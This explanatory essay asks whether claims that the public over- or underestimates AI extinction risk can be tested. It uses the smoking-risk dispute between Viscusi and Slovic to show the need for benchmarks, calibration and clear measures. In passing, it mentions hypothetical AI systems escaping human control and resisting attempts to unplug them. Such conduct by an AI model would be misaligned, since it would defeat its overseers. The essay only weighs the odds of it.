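# Can anyone show that the public over- or underestimates AI risk?

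## What it means to misjudge a risk, and who says the public does

To misjudge a risk is to believe a harm is more or less likely than the best evidence supports. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested for this by comparing people's guesses about causes of death with mortality records. No such records exist for the gravest harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Its possible harms range from biased decisions and lost jobs to systems more capable than people escaping human control and killing everyone. People still accuse one another of overestimating or underestimating these risks, and the accusations intensified in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade.

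David Sacks, an outside technology adviser to President Trump, blamed advocacy campaigns and media coverage for the public's alarm. *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’* (Rozen, 2026) attributes the quoted phrase in its title to him. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in the interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already complained in July that "science fiction" was influencing policy in Washington, and called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" (Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, told Anderson Cooper, who had interviewed Coxon, that he "doesn't need to worry about that particular scenario" (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*,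 2026).

Other people think the danger gets too little attention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that many US policymakers see nothing to worry about, that some "deny the existence of any AI risks", and that "Humanity needs to wake up". Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, said in GZERO Media's *AI is moving faster than our ability to govern it* (2026) that citizens' understanding of what could go wrong is "quite superficial". Andrea Miotti, writing in support of the campaign group ControlAI's cause in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), wants governments to immediately ban AI that far exceeds human abilities, without "waiting for another warning shot".

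### The parts of the claim

A claim that people exaggerate or underestimate a risk has three parts: a belief, a benchmark to compare it with, and the comparison itself. Suppose a survey finds that the typical adult puts the chance of a certain AI disaster before 2036 at 20%, while the best estimate for the same disaster by the same date is 5%. The claim would be that the typical adult overestimates the risk by a factor of four. Someone could dispute the survey, the 5% estimate, or whether both figures concern the same disaster.

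Sacks offers a cause for public concern but doesn't say how concerned the public is or how concerned it should have been. Perhaps campaigners did cause the fear, but health campaigners also taught people, correctly, that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Trump's remark that week that AI executives' calls for regulation are a "hoax" has the same problem, because whether a person is sincere doesn't settle whether the danger they warn of is real.

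Bengio also gives no benchmark, and his complaint is about understanding rather than estimates of risk. Someone with a superficial grasp of AI might overestimate the danger, underestimate it or get it right by luck. More recently, in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (November 2026), he worried that society isn't ready. Tolga Bilge and Miotti make a similar complaint in their post *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Readiness is a separate matter again, since a town can know its flood risk precisely and have no levee. Miotti's own article, at least in its headline demand, is about what governments should do, and gives neither the public's belief about the risk nor a benchmark to compare it with.

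Huang's benchmark seems to be zero, because he calls it "complete nonsense" that AI "is going to be the end of humanity". But a person who puts the chance at 5% also thinks that AI probably won't end humanity, so it isn't clear that Huang has contradicted that person. It is also unclear which policymakers hold the science-fiction beliefs, or how firmly. Six months earlier, Amodei had found indifference in the same city. Opinion may have changed in between, so a claim about what politicians believe should include a date. In a later essay, Amodei finds many policymakers more open to acting, though he worries that their first steps are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

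Marcus justifies his benchmark more fully than the others do. He argues that for AI to kill everyone by 2030, machines would have to want to take over, be superintelligent, survive people's attempts to unplug them, and have a workable way to kill every human. He rejects the first condition for the near future, notes that the second isn't met yet, and says he has never seen anyone in the opposing camp treat the last with any sophistication. This is an argument for a very low probability by 2030, but it is much weaker for 2050, since Marcus himself expects superintelligent machines eventually. His evidence that people hold the belief he corrects is weak, because Anderson Cooper could have looked worried on television while thinking the chance was only 1%.

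Amodei declines to put a number on the risk, writing that nothing in his essay should convey "certainty or even likelihood". If there is any real risk at all, policymakers who deny that it exists are underestimating it, whatever the number is. But whether policymakers who merely shrug are also underestimating it depends on the number, since shrugging would be reasonable if the risk were one in a million but not if it were one in ten.

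Academic versions of the claim more often have an expert benchmark but no measure of what the public believes. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to learn whether public discussion and company priorities reflected what researchers think. They write that public debate "tends to highlight extreme promises and threats", but that debate consists of what prominent people say and newspapers print, and readers may believe little of it. The benchmark is also weaker than it looks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is subtitled "Our survey suggests not", but Karanam, a member of the survey team, cautions that the 3% figure for existential worries "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI. The 3% is also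 the share of researchers who raised the worry, not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Psychologist Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, also has expert forecasts, but compares them with the safety standard Australians want rather than with how dangerous Australians think AI is.

### Probability, the median and calibration

In the days after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, posted that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Marcus reproduces the post, which had drawn 37 million views. Hubinger's number can't be a frequency, like the share of smokers who die of lung cancer, because there is no set of civilisations known to have built advanced AI from which to calculate one.

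A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 100% for how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. A choice between bets gives the number a definite meaning. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is 10% should not care whether a prize depends on the event or on drawing the red ball blindly from an urn with one red ball and nine white ones. (If the event is human extinction, the prize is worthless, but the person can still ask which of the two seems likelier.) Two careful people with different information can have different degrees of belief without either making a mistake in reasoning. But each person's own numbers must be consistent with one another. For example, anyone who gives 10% to extinction by AI within ten years can't give 5% to extinction from any cause within ten years.

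Members of a group disagree, so giving a single estimate for the group also requires a convention, such as the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers on the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported in early 2024 that half of them gave 5% or more, which makes the median about 5%. Headlines soon reported that "researchers" believed in a 5% chance, although a group's median can be a figure that few of its members would defend.

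Whether the public appears to overestimate or underestimate a risk can depend on how its answers are summarized. Suppose five people put some risk at 0%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 90%. Their median is 2% and their average is 20.6%. If the benchmark is 5%, a critic who uses the median will report that the public underestimates the risk, while one who uses the average will report that the public overestimates it about fourfold.

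Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events happen. Measuring it takes many judgments, because a single event can't show whether a 10% forecast was too low or too high. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, about 10 of 100 events they gave a 10% chance will happen. The number will vary by chance, usually between 4 and 16 if the events are independent. If 30 happen, the forecaster's 10% estimates were generally too low, and if none do, they were too high.

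A single estimate of an unrepeated event can't be well or badly calibrated, but it can still be wrong. If half the balls in an urn are red, a person who says there is a 10% chance of drawing red is mistaken even if only one ball is ever drawn, and anyone who looks inside can show it. The contents of the urn are the benchmark, and nobody can inspect a comparable benchmark for AI catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within ten years was not unreasonable, but that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never before made anything that might be smarter than themselves. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (董), a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, includes the exchange.

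Waiting for the outcome gives only limited help in judging estimates of extinction risk. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to check them. Suppose instead that ten years pass without extinction. Someone who had put the risk over that period at 5% gave survival a 95% chance, and someone who had put it at 10% gave survival a 90% chance, so the evidence favours the lower estimate by only 95 to 90. Survival would be strong evidence against an estimate of 90%, by 95 to 10 when compared with the 5% estimate, but it would do little to settle whether 1%, 5% or 10% was the best estimate.

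Amodei uses the word more loosely when he writes that people who don't build AI systems are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often tidy theoretical stories turn out wrong. To test this as a claim about calibration in the strict sense, someone would have to gather many predictions about AI behaviour from people outside the laboratories, with probabilities attached, and check them against events. Without that record, the word means roughly "overconfident, in my experience", which may be true but which an outsider can't check.

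### Number, worry and policy

People who say the public is wrong about AI risk may mean that its estimate of the risk is wrong, that its worry is out of proportion, or that it wants the wrong policies. Someone can consistently give a low estimate for one risk and still worry a lot about AI. Marcus, for example, thinks that extinction by 2030 is not going to happen, but also that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic may prove one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

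Worry depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million deaths on average, roughly the toll of the Second World War. By that measure, someone who learns that the chance is 1% rather than 10% still has plenty to worry about. Some people distrust this calculation when the probability is small and based on guesswork. Surveys of the public's estimates can't resolve this disagreement about how to treat uncertain harms.

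Some complaints that fear of AI is out of proportion are about attention. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe talk of AI killing everyone will miss "real risks, like economic or societal destabilization". Researchers can at least test this claim, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, the Zurich universities' digitalisation programme. Participants read different accounts of AI risk. Those about existential threats made people more afraid of such threats, but participants remained "much more worried about present risks", as Gilardi told the University of Zurich. This is decent evidence that talk of extinction doesn't push nearer problems out of people's minds. However, reading a text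 in an experiment is mild exposure compared with the coverage of September 2026, and the result doesn't show how much worry either kind of risk deserves.

The case for a pause in AI development depends on the chance of catastrophe, how much a pause would reduce that chance, and what the downsides of a pause would be. Suppose two people both put the chance at 5%. One thinks a pause would halve it, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, and supports a pause. The other expects development to move to another country, leaving the risk unchanged, and opposes a pause. Neither has misjudged the risk relative to the other. People who warn about AI also differ on policy. Miotti wants prohibition, while Amodei asked in January for limited rules until there is stronger evidence. Voters who see a risk also don't all support a pause. In a September 2026 Politico poll described in *The Majority of Americans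 Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), about two thirds of voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause.

Huang's argument that overreaction could slow adoption and weaken America's competitive position is also about the harm policy could do. It could be correct even if the public estimated the danger perfectly. Sacks's view that the United States needs no new regulation, because developers would be liable for harm, is likewise about law.

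Testing a claim that the public's estimate of a risk is too high or too low takes several steps. Smoking is a good example, because the true rates were well known and researchers still could not agree on whether smokers overestimate the danger. For AI, the tester has to specify the harm, the date and the measure, then find a benchmark without an observed rate to rely on. The tester must also ask people for their estimates without suggesting an answer, and make sure that the estimates and the benchmark describe the same thing. The public's record on questions that events have already settled offers a separate check. Studying politicians requires different methods, since they seldom fill in surveys and observers mostly infer their beliefs from what they do.

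## The smoking dispute, where the true rate was known

The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men, and issued further reports on smoking almost every year afterwards. By the 1980s, researchers had published risk figures that could be compared with smokers' guesses. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist, compared the two and concluded that smokers greatly overestimate the danger. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, used some of the same evidence and concluded that young smokers underestimate it. They argued in journals, then testified for opposite sides in federal court.

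### The number out of 100

Viscusi's first data came from a 1985 national telephone survey of 3,119 people aged 16 or over. Interviewers asked how many "among 100 cigarette smokers" would get lung cancer "because they smoke". The average answer was 43. Smokers' answers were a few points lower than nonsmokers' on average, but Viscusi (1990) reported in *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* that both groups greatly overestimated the risk.

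In his 2005 testimony for the tobacco companies, *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, Viscusi used estimates from the Surgeon General and the National Cancer Institute to calculate that 6 to 13 of every 100 smokers, or about 10, develop lung cancer. By that benchmark, the public overestimated the risk by a factor of about four. Viscusi acknowledged that any such figure depends on how much people smoke and for how many years, which the interviewers' question didn't specify.

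Viscusi ran his own survey in North Carolina in 1991 to find out whether the error was limited to lung cancer. He added a question about deaths from all the illnesses that smoking causes and another about smokers' life expectancy. A national survey and a Massachusetts survey later repeated both questions.

| Survey | Lung cancer, per 100 smokers | Deaths from smoking, per 100 smokers | Years of life lost (men / women) |
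|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, national | 43 | – | – |
| 1991, North Carolina | 38 | 54 | 8.5 / 13.2 |
| 1997, national | 47 | 50 | 10.1 / 14.8 |
| 1998, Massachusetts | 48 | 54 | 10.1 / 15.9 |
| Viscusi's benchmark | 6–13 | 18–36 | 3.6–7.2 |

The testimony almost certainly swaps the men's and women's life expectancy figures for 1997 by mistake, since the women's figures are higher in the other two surveys. Smokers alone gave lower estimates of years lost, from 6.9 for men in 1991 to 13.2 for women in 1998. Viscusi called the smokers' answers nearly accurate, which is fair for the men in 1991 but not for the women in any year.

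The lung cancer result is the strongest of the three, because no plausible benchmark comes near 43. The result for all deaths is much weaker. In 1994 Richard Doll and his colleagues, who had followed a large group of British doctors for forty years, concluded that smoking eventually kills about half of all regular smokers. If the "100 smokers" in the question are people who never quit, the public's answers of 50 and 54 were about right. If they include people who quit, a lower benchmark is fairer. Viscusi's rule is to compare beliefs with the scientific evidence at the time of the survey, which seems sensible, but the British result was already three years old by the 1997 survey. The only criticisms he mentions are from researchers who thought the Surgeon General's estimates were too high because the people studied weren't representative.

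Viscusi also argued that people act sensibly on their beliefs. In the 1985 data, those who gave higher estimates were less likely to smoke, as an economic model of risky purchases would predict. People aged 16 to 21 gave an average estimate of 49, against 42 for older people, so in his 1992 book, *Smoking: Making the Risky Decision*, he saw little sense in campaigns to make young people more aware of the risk. If inflated beliefs keep people from smoking, accurate ones should lead some of them to smoke, and he told the court that accurate information would have that effect if people found it convincing. Reason's *Up in Smoke* (1993) welcomed the book for demolishing the stereotype of smokers as "nicotine slaves". The economist Lester Lave described it in a review as a long defence of people's ability to make reasoned decisions about smoking. In 2002, in the Cato Institute's *New Cigarette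 Paternalism*, Viscusi argued that standard economics gives little reason for broad government efforts to discourage smoking, because smokers bear most of the risk themselves.

A single survey can't establish that the beliefs cause the behaviour. Smokers might give lower estimates because they smoke and want to feel better about it. Krosnick (2006) found that "remarkably little scientific work" had explored whether beliefs about the health risks influence smoking.

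### The lawyers' survey

A group of law firms commissioned the 1985 survey, and its first page was marked "In Anticipation of Litigation". Viscusi testified that a lawyer at Jones Day phoned him in 1986 or 1987 to ask for his expertise on hazard warnings. At a meeting, the firm's lawyers showed him several file drawers of articles, and he found the survey among them. It struck him because respondents had to answer in numbers, which he had not seen in other surveys of beliefs about smoking. The industry paid him for an initial check of the results. He then asked to use the data in his own research, and says he did that work without pay or conditions.

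Viscusi ran the 1991 survey without the industry's money or knowledge. As he understood it, the industry paid for the 1997 survey. It also paid for the 1998 survey, which gathered evidence for Massachusetts's lawsuit against the companies. The 1991 survey, the only one of the four without industry or defence money, produced the lowest lung cancer figure, 38. Viscusi offers explanations unrelated to funding, namely that the sample was small and came from North Carolina, the leading tobacco state.

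The funding doesn't explain the high answers, because surveys by Viscusi's critics produced them too. Annenberg-I, a 1999 survey of people aged 14 to 22 that Viscusi cites, used a very similar question and got an average of about 56. *Smoking Risks in Spain*, by Antoñanzas, Viscusi and colleagues, reported an average of about 50 from 2,571 people in a country with a shorter history of anti-smoking campaigns. Smokers there averaged 46 and people who had never smoked averaged 53. The funding may have had more influence on which question became the standard one, since high answers from smokers are useful to a defence lawyer.

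According to Cummings (2004), in *Are Smokers Adequately Informed*, the industry's case in court rested on the premise that smokers were adequately informed about the risks. If they were, they had chosen to smoke knowing the risks, and the companies owed them nothing for the consequences. By 2005 Viscusi had testified for the companies at about eight trials and given depositions in around 25 tobacco cases. For his work on *United States v. Philip Morris*, in which the US government sued the companies under racketeering law, they had paid him just under $85,000, not counting the last few weeks of preparation. He said that tobacco made up a third or less of his work as an expert witness and that plaintiffs had hired him in most of his cases. Slovic and the psychologist Neil Weinstein testified against the companies in the same case, and the government submitted Weinstein's evidence as *Written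 Direct Examination of Neil Weinstein, Ph.D*.

### Whose risk

Slovic (1998), in *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks*, accepts that people give high estimates of the risks of smoking. He argues that these estimates don't adequately measure what people know, because they leave out how smokers see their own risk, how bad the diseases are, how the harm builds up over thousands of cigarettes, and how hard it is to stop.

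The interviewers had asked about 100 imaginary smokers, but many studies have found that people think their own risk is lower than that of others in the same situation. This tendency is strongest when people feel in control of the hazard or expect to see warning signs early, and smokers tend to do both. A smoker could say that 43 out of 100 will get lung cancer and still feel sure of being among the other 57.

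Viscusi replied that this optimism comes from how researchers usually ask the question, since few people will find fault with themselves when asked whether they are above or below average. He also pointed to Annenberg-II, a later survey on which Slovic and Weinstein both worked. When its interviewers asked smokers to compare themselves with the average smoker, most said their risk was about the same. The rest split fairly evenly between higher and lower, and most of those who said lower did smoke less than average. In Annenberg-I, 88% of smokers called smoking somewhat or very risky to a person's health, and 94% said the same about their own health.

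Viscusi's best reply is that smokers can think they are at less risk than other smokers and still overestimate their own risk. A smoker who puts the risk at 43 in 100 for smokers in general and 25 in 100 for herself is an optimist by Slovic's measure, but her estimate for herself is too high against a benchmark of 10 in 100.

Weinstein suspected that smokers don't like telling an interviewer that they are safer than other smokers, since the interviewer might ask them why. In 2005, he and two colleagues published a study, based on a 2003 national telephone survey, that didn't require smokers to make this comparison. Interviewers asked a random half of the smokers how likely the average smoker of their own sex was to develop lung cancer, and asked the other half about their own chances. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), smokers rated the average smoker's risk at 3.77 and their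 own at 3.17. Because the split was random, light and heavy smokers should have been about equally common in both halves, so the gap can't come from light smokers correctly reporting a lower risk. Some of it may come from smokers who meant to quit, since nobody asked them to assume that they would keep smoking.

The five-point scale has no true value to compare answers with, so this result alone shows optimism but not underestimation. Another question in the survey could be checked against a true value. According to a 2007 Institute of Medicine review, more than half of current smokers thought their own risk was at most twice a nonsmoker's, but even the lightest daily smokers had about nine times a nonsmoker's risk. Smokers' ratings of their own risk also hardly rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked, though the real risk rises steeply.

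So smokers overestimate the number of smokers who get lung cancer and underestimate how much smoking multiplies the risk. Both can be true of the same person. Someone who thinks that 43 in 100 smokers and 20 in 100 nonsmokers get the disease is far too high on both counts, yet believes that smoking only doubles the risk. (Krosnick and colleagues later asked for both numbers, in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*.)

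In the Spanish survey, Antoñanzas and colleagues asked how many smokers die of lung cancer for each nonsmoker who does. Half the respondents said 5 or fewer, but a minority of very large answers pulled the average up to 11.5. The researchers treated the answers as estimates of how much likelier smokers are to get the disease, but the question, taken literally, is about a ratio of deaths, which also depends on how many people smoke. If a third of adults smoke and each is ten times as likely to die of lung cancer, then five smokers die for every nonsmoker, and the median answer is exactly right.

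### How bad, how soon, how hard to stop

Slovic begins his discussion of severity by noting that people mean different things by "risk". Lennart Sjöberg had asked people to judge the relative risk of 43 unpleasant outcomes. Catching a cold and being bothered by a drunk in the subway ranked highest, far above smoking, alcohol and AIDS, presumably because people took the question to be about likelihood. When researchers asked instead about activities that might lead to AIDS, or to a cold, people judged the trivial hazards less risky than the serious ones. Slovic prefers a definition that combines probability and severity, and he compares a young smoker to a patient about to have throat surgery. A doctor can tell the patient that he will almost certainly lose normal speech, but can't easily convey what that is like.

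Slovic had no data showing that young people don't know what lung cancer is like. He wrote only that he had "seen no evidence" that they realistically do. Viscusi answered that Slovic had conceded in a deposition that it would be difficult to think of a disease that people dread more. The 2003 survey gives Slovic some support. Only 44% of respondents, and 38% of current smokers, knew that fewer than a quarter of lung cancer patients are cured, and 27% thought that half or more are. But this doesn't show that people underestimate the risk of dying. Someone who expects 43 cases and thinks half of them curable still expects more than 20 deaths, and respondents asked directly about lung cancer deaths in Viscusi's surveys gave average estimates of 38 and 48.

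Slovic had better evidence for his case about timing. A pack a day for forty years comes to about 300,000 cigarettes, and he doubted that smokers grasp how the harm adds up. In an experiment by William Diamond, some participants read that a fictional poison builds up in the body, and others read that each dose either makes you sick or passes straight through. Both groups read that five doses carried a 50% chance of succumbing. Those who read that the poison builds up were more willing to be exposed to it and tended to think the first few doses were safe.

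To see whether young smokers think this way, Slovic surveyed students in grades nine to twelve in a small coastal town in Oregon. Fifty smoked six or more cigarettes a day, 48 smoked between one and five, and 223 didn't smoke. He asked whether they agreed with five statements about a person who smokes a pack a day from the age of 16. Nearly everyone, smokers and nonsmokers alike, agreed that this would eventually harm the person's health, and a similarly high proportion agreed that every cigarette does a little harm. But about a third of the heavier smokers agreed that there is "really no risk at all" for the first few years. About 40% thought the very next cigarette would probably do no harm, and half thought that harm is rare before many years of steady smoking. Nonsmokers were considerably less likely to agree with these last three statements.

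A third of fifty is about seventeen teenagers in one town, so the true share among similar smokers could easily be 20% or 45%. The last of the three statements is also hard to score, because the deadliest effects of smoking usually do take many years. And some students must have contradicted themselves, agreeing both that every cigarette does harm and that the next one probably won't. They may have held both beliefs at once, or they may have answered without much thought.

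Viscusi used larger surveys to argue that the data "strongly refute" Slovic on this point. In Annenberg-II, 74% of smokers aged 14 to 17 and 78% of nonsmokers rejected the idea that the first few years of smoking carry no risk. In Annenberg-I, 84% of smokers aged 14 to 22 agreed that smoking for just a few years can damage the lungs of people their age. In a 2001 survey by Weinstein and Slovic, 92% of 15- to 19-year-olds disagreed that it is safe to smoke only during high school or college and then quit.

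The two sides' figures are closer than the dispute suggests. If 74% of teenage smokers rejected the idea, as many as 26% did not, which is compatible with the third that Slovic found among fifty students. Viscusi was describing most young smokers, and Slovic a minority of them. However, the gap between smokers and nonsmokers was wide in Oregon but only four percentage points in Annenberg-II, which removes much of the evidence that people who take up smoking are especially prone to the mistake.

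That leaves addiction. Slovic cited Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan study that surveyed high school seniors and contacted them again five to six years later. He later testified that 85% of seniors who smoked occasionally said they probably or definitely wouldn't be smoking in five years. Of those who smoked one to five cigarettes a day, only about 30% had quit at the follow-up, and more than 40% were smoking more. Viscusi correctly objected that the prediction came from one group and the outcome from another. Of the occasional smokers, who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 57.8% had quit.

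Viscusi then compared outcomes only with the people who had said "definitely not". By that count smokers were too pessimistic about quitting, since 28% of the occasional smokers said they definitely wouldn't be smoking and twice as many quit. Among those who smoked a pack or more a day, 5.2% said "definitely not" and 13.2% quit. But this leaves out everyone who said "probably not", which is also a prediction.

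A fairer test assigns a probability to "probably", which must mean at least a 50% chance. If "definitely" counts as 100% and "probably" as 50%, the occasional smokers expected about 57% of their group to quit, and 58% did. If "probably" meant 75%, they expected 71% to quit and were too optimistic. Whether they were too optimistic therefore depends on what they meant by "probably". The pack-a-day smokers were too optimistic on either reading. Of these, 32% had said they would probably or definitely quit, which even on the lower reading means they expected 19% to quit, and 13% did.

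Young people don't seem to think quitting is easy in general. In the 2001 survey, only 1% of 15- to 19-year-olds said quitting would be easy for someone who had smoked half a pack a day for several years, and 64% said it would be almost impossible or so hard that most people fail. Here again, people can be more optimistic about themselves than about smokers in general.

Slovic took smokers' regret as further evidence. He asked 58 University of Oregon students who smoked daily whether they would start again if they could go back, and 55% said no, while 36% said yes. Among those who had smoked for five years or more, 65% said no. Viscusi thought such questions nearly worthless because the choice is impossible, people can't separate what they knew then from what they know now, and the version in Annenberg-II came after many questions that stressed the dangers. Regret also doesn't show that someone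 misjudged the odds, because people regret losing fair bets too.

### The same people, asked again

In 2000, Viscusi criticized the form of Slovic's questions in a comment titled "The Perils of Qualitative Smoking Risk Measures". He later said in court that to judge whether people's beliefs are too high or too low, "you must elicit quantitative responses". If a teenager calls smoking "very risky", no one can calculate how far off the answer is, because "very risky" doesn't correspond to a number. Slovic's five statements in Oregon have the same problem.

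Slovic (2000), in *Rejoinder*, repeated that Viscusi had ignored optimism and hadn't shown that smokers appreciate addiction or how the harm accumulates. He also called the numbers "so highly determined by methodological biases as to be completely unreliable".

Annenberg-II was a rough test of this charge. Interviewers first asked people how many of 100 men and women who had smoked for their entire adult lives would die of lung cancer. The median answer was about 55, and the averages were 48.5 for adults and 60.4 for people aged 14 to 22. Two questions later, the interviewers pointed out that all 100 smokers would eventually die of something, and asked people to think again and divide the deaths among car accidents, heart disease, stroke, lung cancer and all other causes. The average for lung cancer fell to about 26.

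Viscusi called the second question biased. The interviewers varied the order of the first three causes but always put lung cancer fourth, and kept a running tally so that the deaths couldn't exceed 100. Some people had used up all 100 before they got to lung cancer, and more ran out while answering it. He showed that the earlier a cause came in the list, the more deaths people gave it. Even so, he said, 26 was well above the true rate. He added that people had moved deaths from lung cancer to heart disease and stroke, which smoking also causes, so their estimate of smoking's total toll had gone up.

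The last of these replies doesn't work. The second question was about what smokers die of, whether or not smoking was the cause, and many nonsmokers also die of heart disease and stroke. His complaint about the order is plausible, but since lung cancer was always fourth on the list, nobody can tell how much of the fall the order explains. The complaint also weakens his own case. If a position in a list can shift answers noticeably, so can having no list, because a person asked only about lung cancer has no reason to allow for other causes of death.

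Viscusi also defended the original question by arguing that people with no real belief would guess at random, whereas the averages stayed about the same from survey to survey. Weinstein agreed under questioning that they consistently fell between about 40 and 60. But this shows only that the same question reliably gets the same answer. People who have no idea and say "fifty-fifty" would also be consistent, and suspiciously many answers to this question are 50.

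People put lung cancer well above 10 in 100 under both questions, so "completely unreliable" goes too far. But the size of the error depended heavily on the question. The same respondents gave estimates about five times Viscusi's benchmark and then, a few minutes later, less than three times it. The true gap is smaller still, because people who smoke all their adult lives face a higher risk than smokers in general, the group for which he calculated the 10.

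### What it takes to know a risk

More surveys could have settled some of this dispute, such as whether smokers think they are safer than other smokers, how many teenagers think the first few years of smoking are harmless, and whether more heavy smokers expect to quit than actually do. Weinstein's comparison of random halves of his sample is good evidence that, on average, smokers do think they are safer than other smokers. Viscusi and Slovic disagreed about these questions partly because each preferred his own surveys.

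Surveys could not settle what counts as knowing the risk of smoking. Suppose a seventeen-year-old says that 43 out of 100 smokers will get lung cancer, thinks the first few years don't count, has never met anyone with the disease, and plans to stop at 25. Viscusi and Slovic could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether she knows the risk. Viscusi would compare her estimate with the scientific one and conclude that she isn't underestimating the risk, because her estimate is higher. Slovic would also expect her to appreciate how severe the illness is, how the harm builds up and how hard it is to stop. According to Viscusi, Weinstein added that smokers should be able to compare smoking with driving, drinking and illegal drugs. Viscusi thought this was beside the point, because nobody has to choose between smoking and driving.

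Both standards have a flaw. Viscusi's uses a single number to represent everything a smoker might want to know, and people's errors about that number favour the defence. Slovic's is a list of things to appreciate, so it can show that people fall short but never that they overestimate a risk. He concludes that because young people fail to appreciate the consequences, they "can be said to underestimate the risks of smoking". Underestimating ordinarily means giving too low an estimate, but his evidence mostly shows that their knowledge is limited, which is a different and perhaps more serious problem.

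We could also choose between the standards by asking whether better knowledge would change what people do. Viscusi cited two large trials to argue that it wouldn't. COMMIT, a community programme for adult smokers, hardly changed the rate at which they quit. The Hutchinson project gave schoolchildren more than 45 hours of lessons on smoking over several years, and they went on to smoke as much as pupils who had none. Viscusi took this as a sign that smokers and potential smokers already knew the risks, but it could equally mean that addiction or friends who smoke outweigh what lessons teach. Viscusi himself thought consumers lacked some information. In the 1998 conference paper that Slovic was answering, he urged the government to help compile and publish the comparative risks of different ways of smoking, so that consumers could make more informed decisions.

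In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler held the tobacco companies liable for conspiracy and for violating the racketeering law. She ordered them to publish corrective statements about the health effects of smoking (Wigmore, *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies*). Her verdict concerned the companies' conduct and doesn't show that the public underestimated the danger, because a company can mislead people who already overestimate it.

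## Say which risk is meant, and in which measure

Viscusi's benchmark of about 10 in 100 is an absolute risk, meaning the chance that a harm happens to someone exposed to its cause. But some people who never smoke get lung cancer, and someone deciding whether to smoke may care more about what smoking adds. Attributable risk is the chance of the harm with exposure minus the chance without it, and relative risk is the first chance divided by the second. Smokers overestimated the absolute risk and underestimated the relative risk, so whether "smokers overestimate the risk" is true depends on the measure.

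### Two questions, three measures

Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher at Stanford, and six colleagues covered all three measures with two questions in *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* (2017). They asked people to imagine 1,000 randomly chosen American adults "who never smoked cigarettes at all during their lives" and say how many would ever get lung cancer. They then asked the same about 1,000 adults who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years, starting at age 20. Unlike Viscusi's question, the second question specified how much and for how long the smokers had smoked.

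The researchers used three samples. In 2000, interviewers telephoned a random national sample of about 460 current and former smokers. In 2006, 801 current and former smokers answered online in return for points they could exchange for gifts, so that sample wasn't representative. A national sample of about 960 people in 2009 also included people who had never smoked.

The researchers used benchmark risks of about 3% for these smokers and 0.4% for people who never smoked. The attributable risk is therefore just under 3 percentage points, and the relative risk is about 7.

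In the 2000 survey, the average answer for smokers was 48%. The paper reports that 99.5% of respondents overestimated this absolute risk. That figure looks slightly too high, because 10.3% of respondents answered 50 or fewer out of 1,000, and it is right only if nearly all of them picked a number between 31 and 50. Even if none of them did, about nine in ten respondents overestimated the absolute risk. About three quarters also overestimated the attributable risk, but 74.6% underestimated the relative risk, and the median answer implied that smoking multiplies the risk by only 2.5.

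Suppose a former smoker answers 200 for nonsmokers and 500 for smokers. Her absolute risk for smokers is 50%, about 17 times the benchmark. Her attributable risk is 50 minus 20, or 30 percentage points, more than ten times the benchmark. Her relative risk is 50 divided by 20, or 2.5, about a third of the benchmark. A tobacco company's lawyer could truthfully tell a court that she overestimates the risk, and the opposing lawyer could truthfully say that she underestimates it, because they would be using different measures.

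The later samples gave lower absolute risks but much the same relative risks:

| Respondents | Median for 1,000 nonsmokers | Median for 1,000 smokers | Median relative risk | Share below 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, current and former smokers | 100 | 500 | 2.5 | 74.6% |
| 2006, current and former smokers | 60 | 250 | 2.3 | 79.5% |
| 2009, current and former smokers | 50 | 300 | 2.5 | 77.2% |
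| 2009, never smoked | 50 | 400 | 4.9 | 59.7% |

The median is the better summary of relative risk here, because a few respondents gave tiny numbers for nonsmokers and so produced enormous ratios (someone who says 1 for nonsmokers and 500 for smokers has a relative risk of 500). These ratios raised the average in 2000 to 26.7, which on its own would suggest that people overestimate this measure as well.

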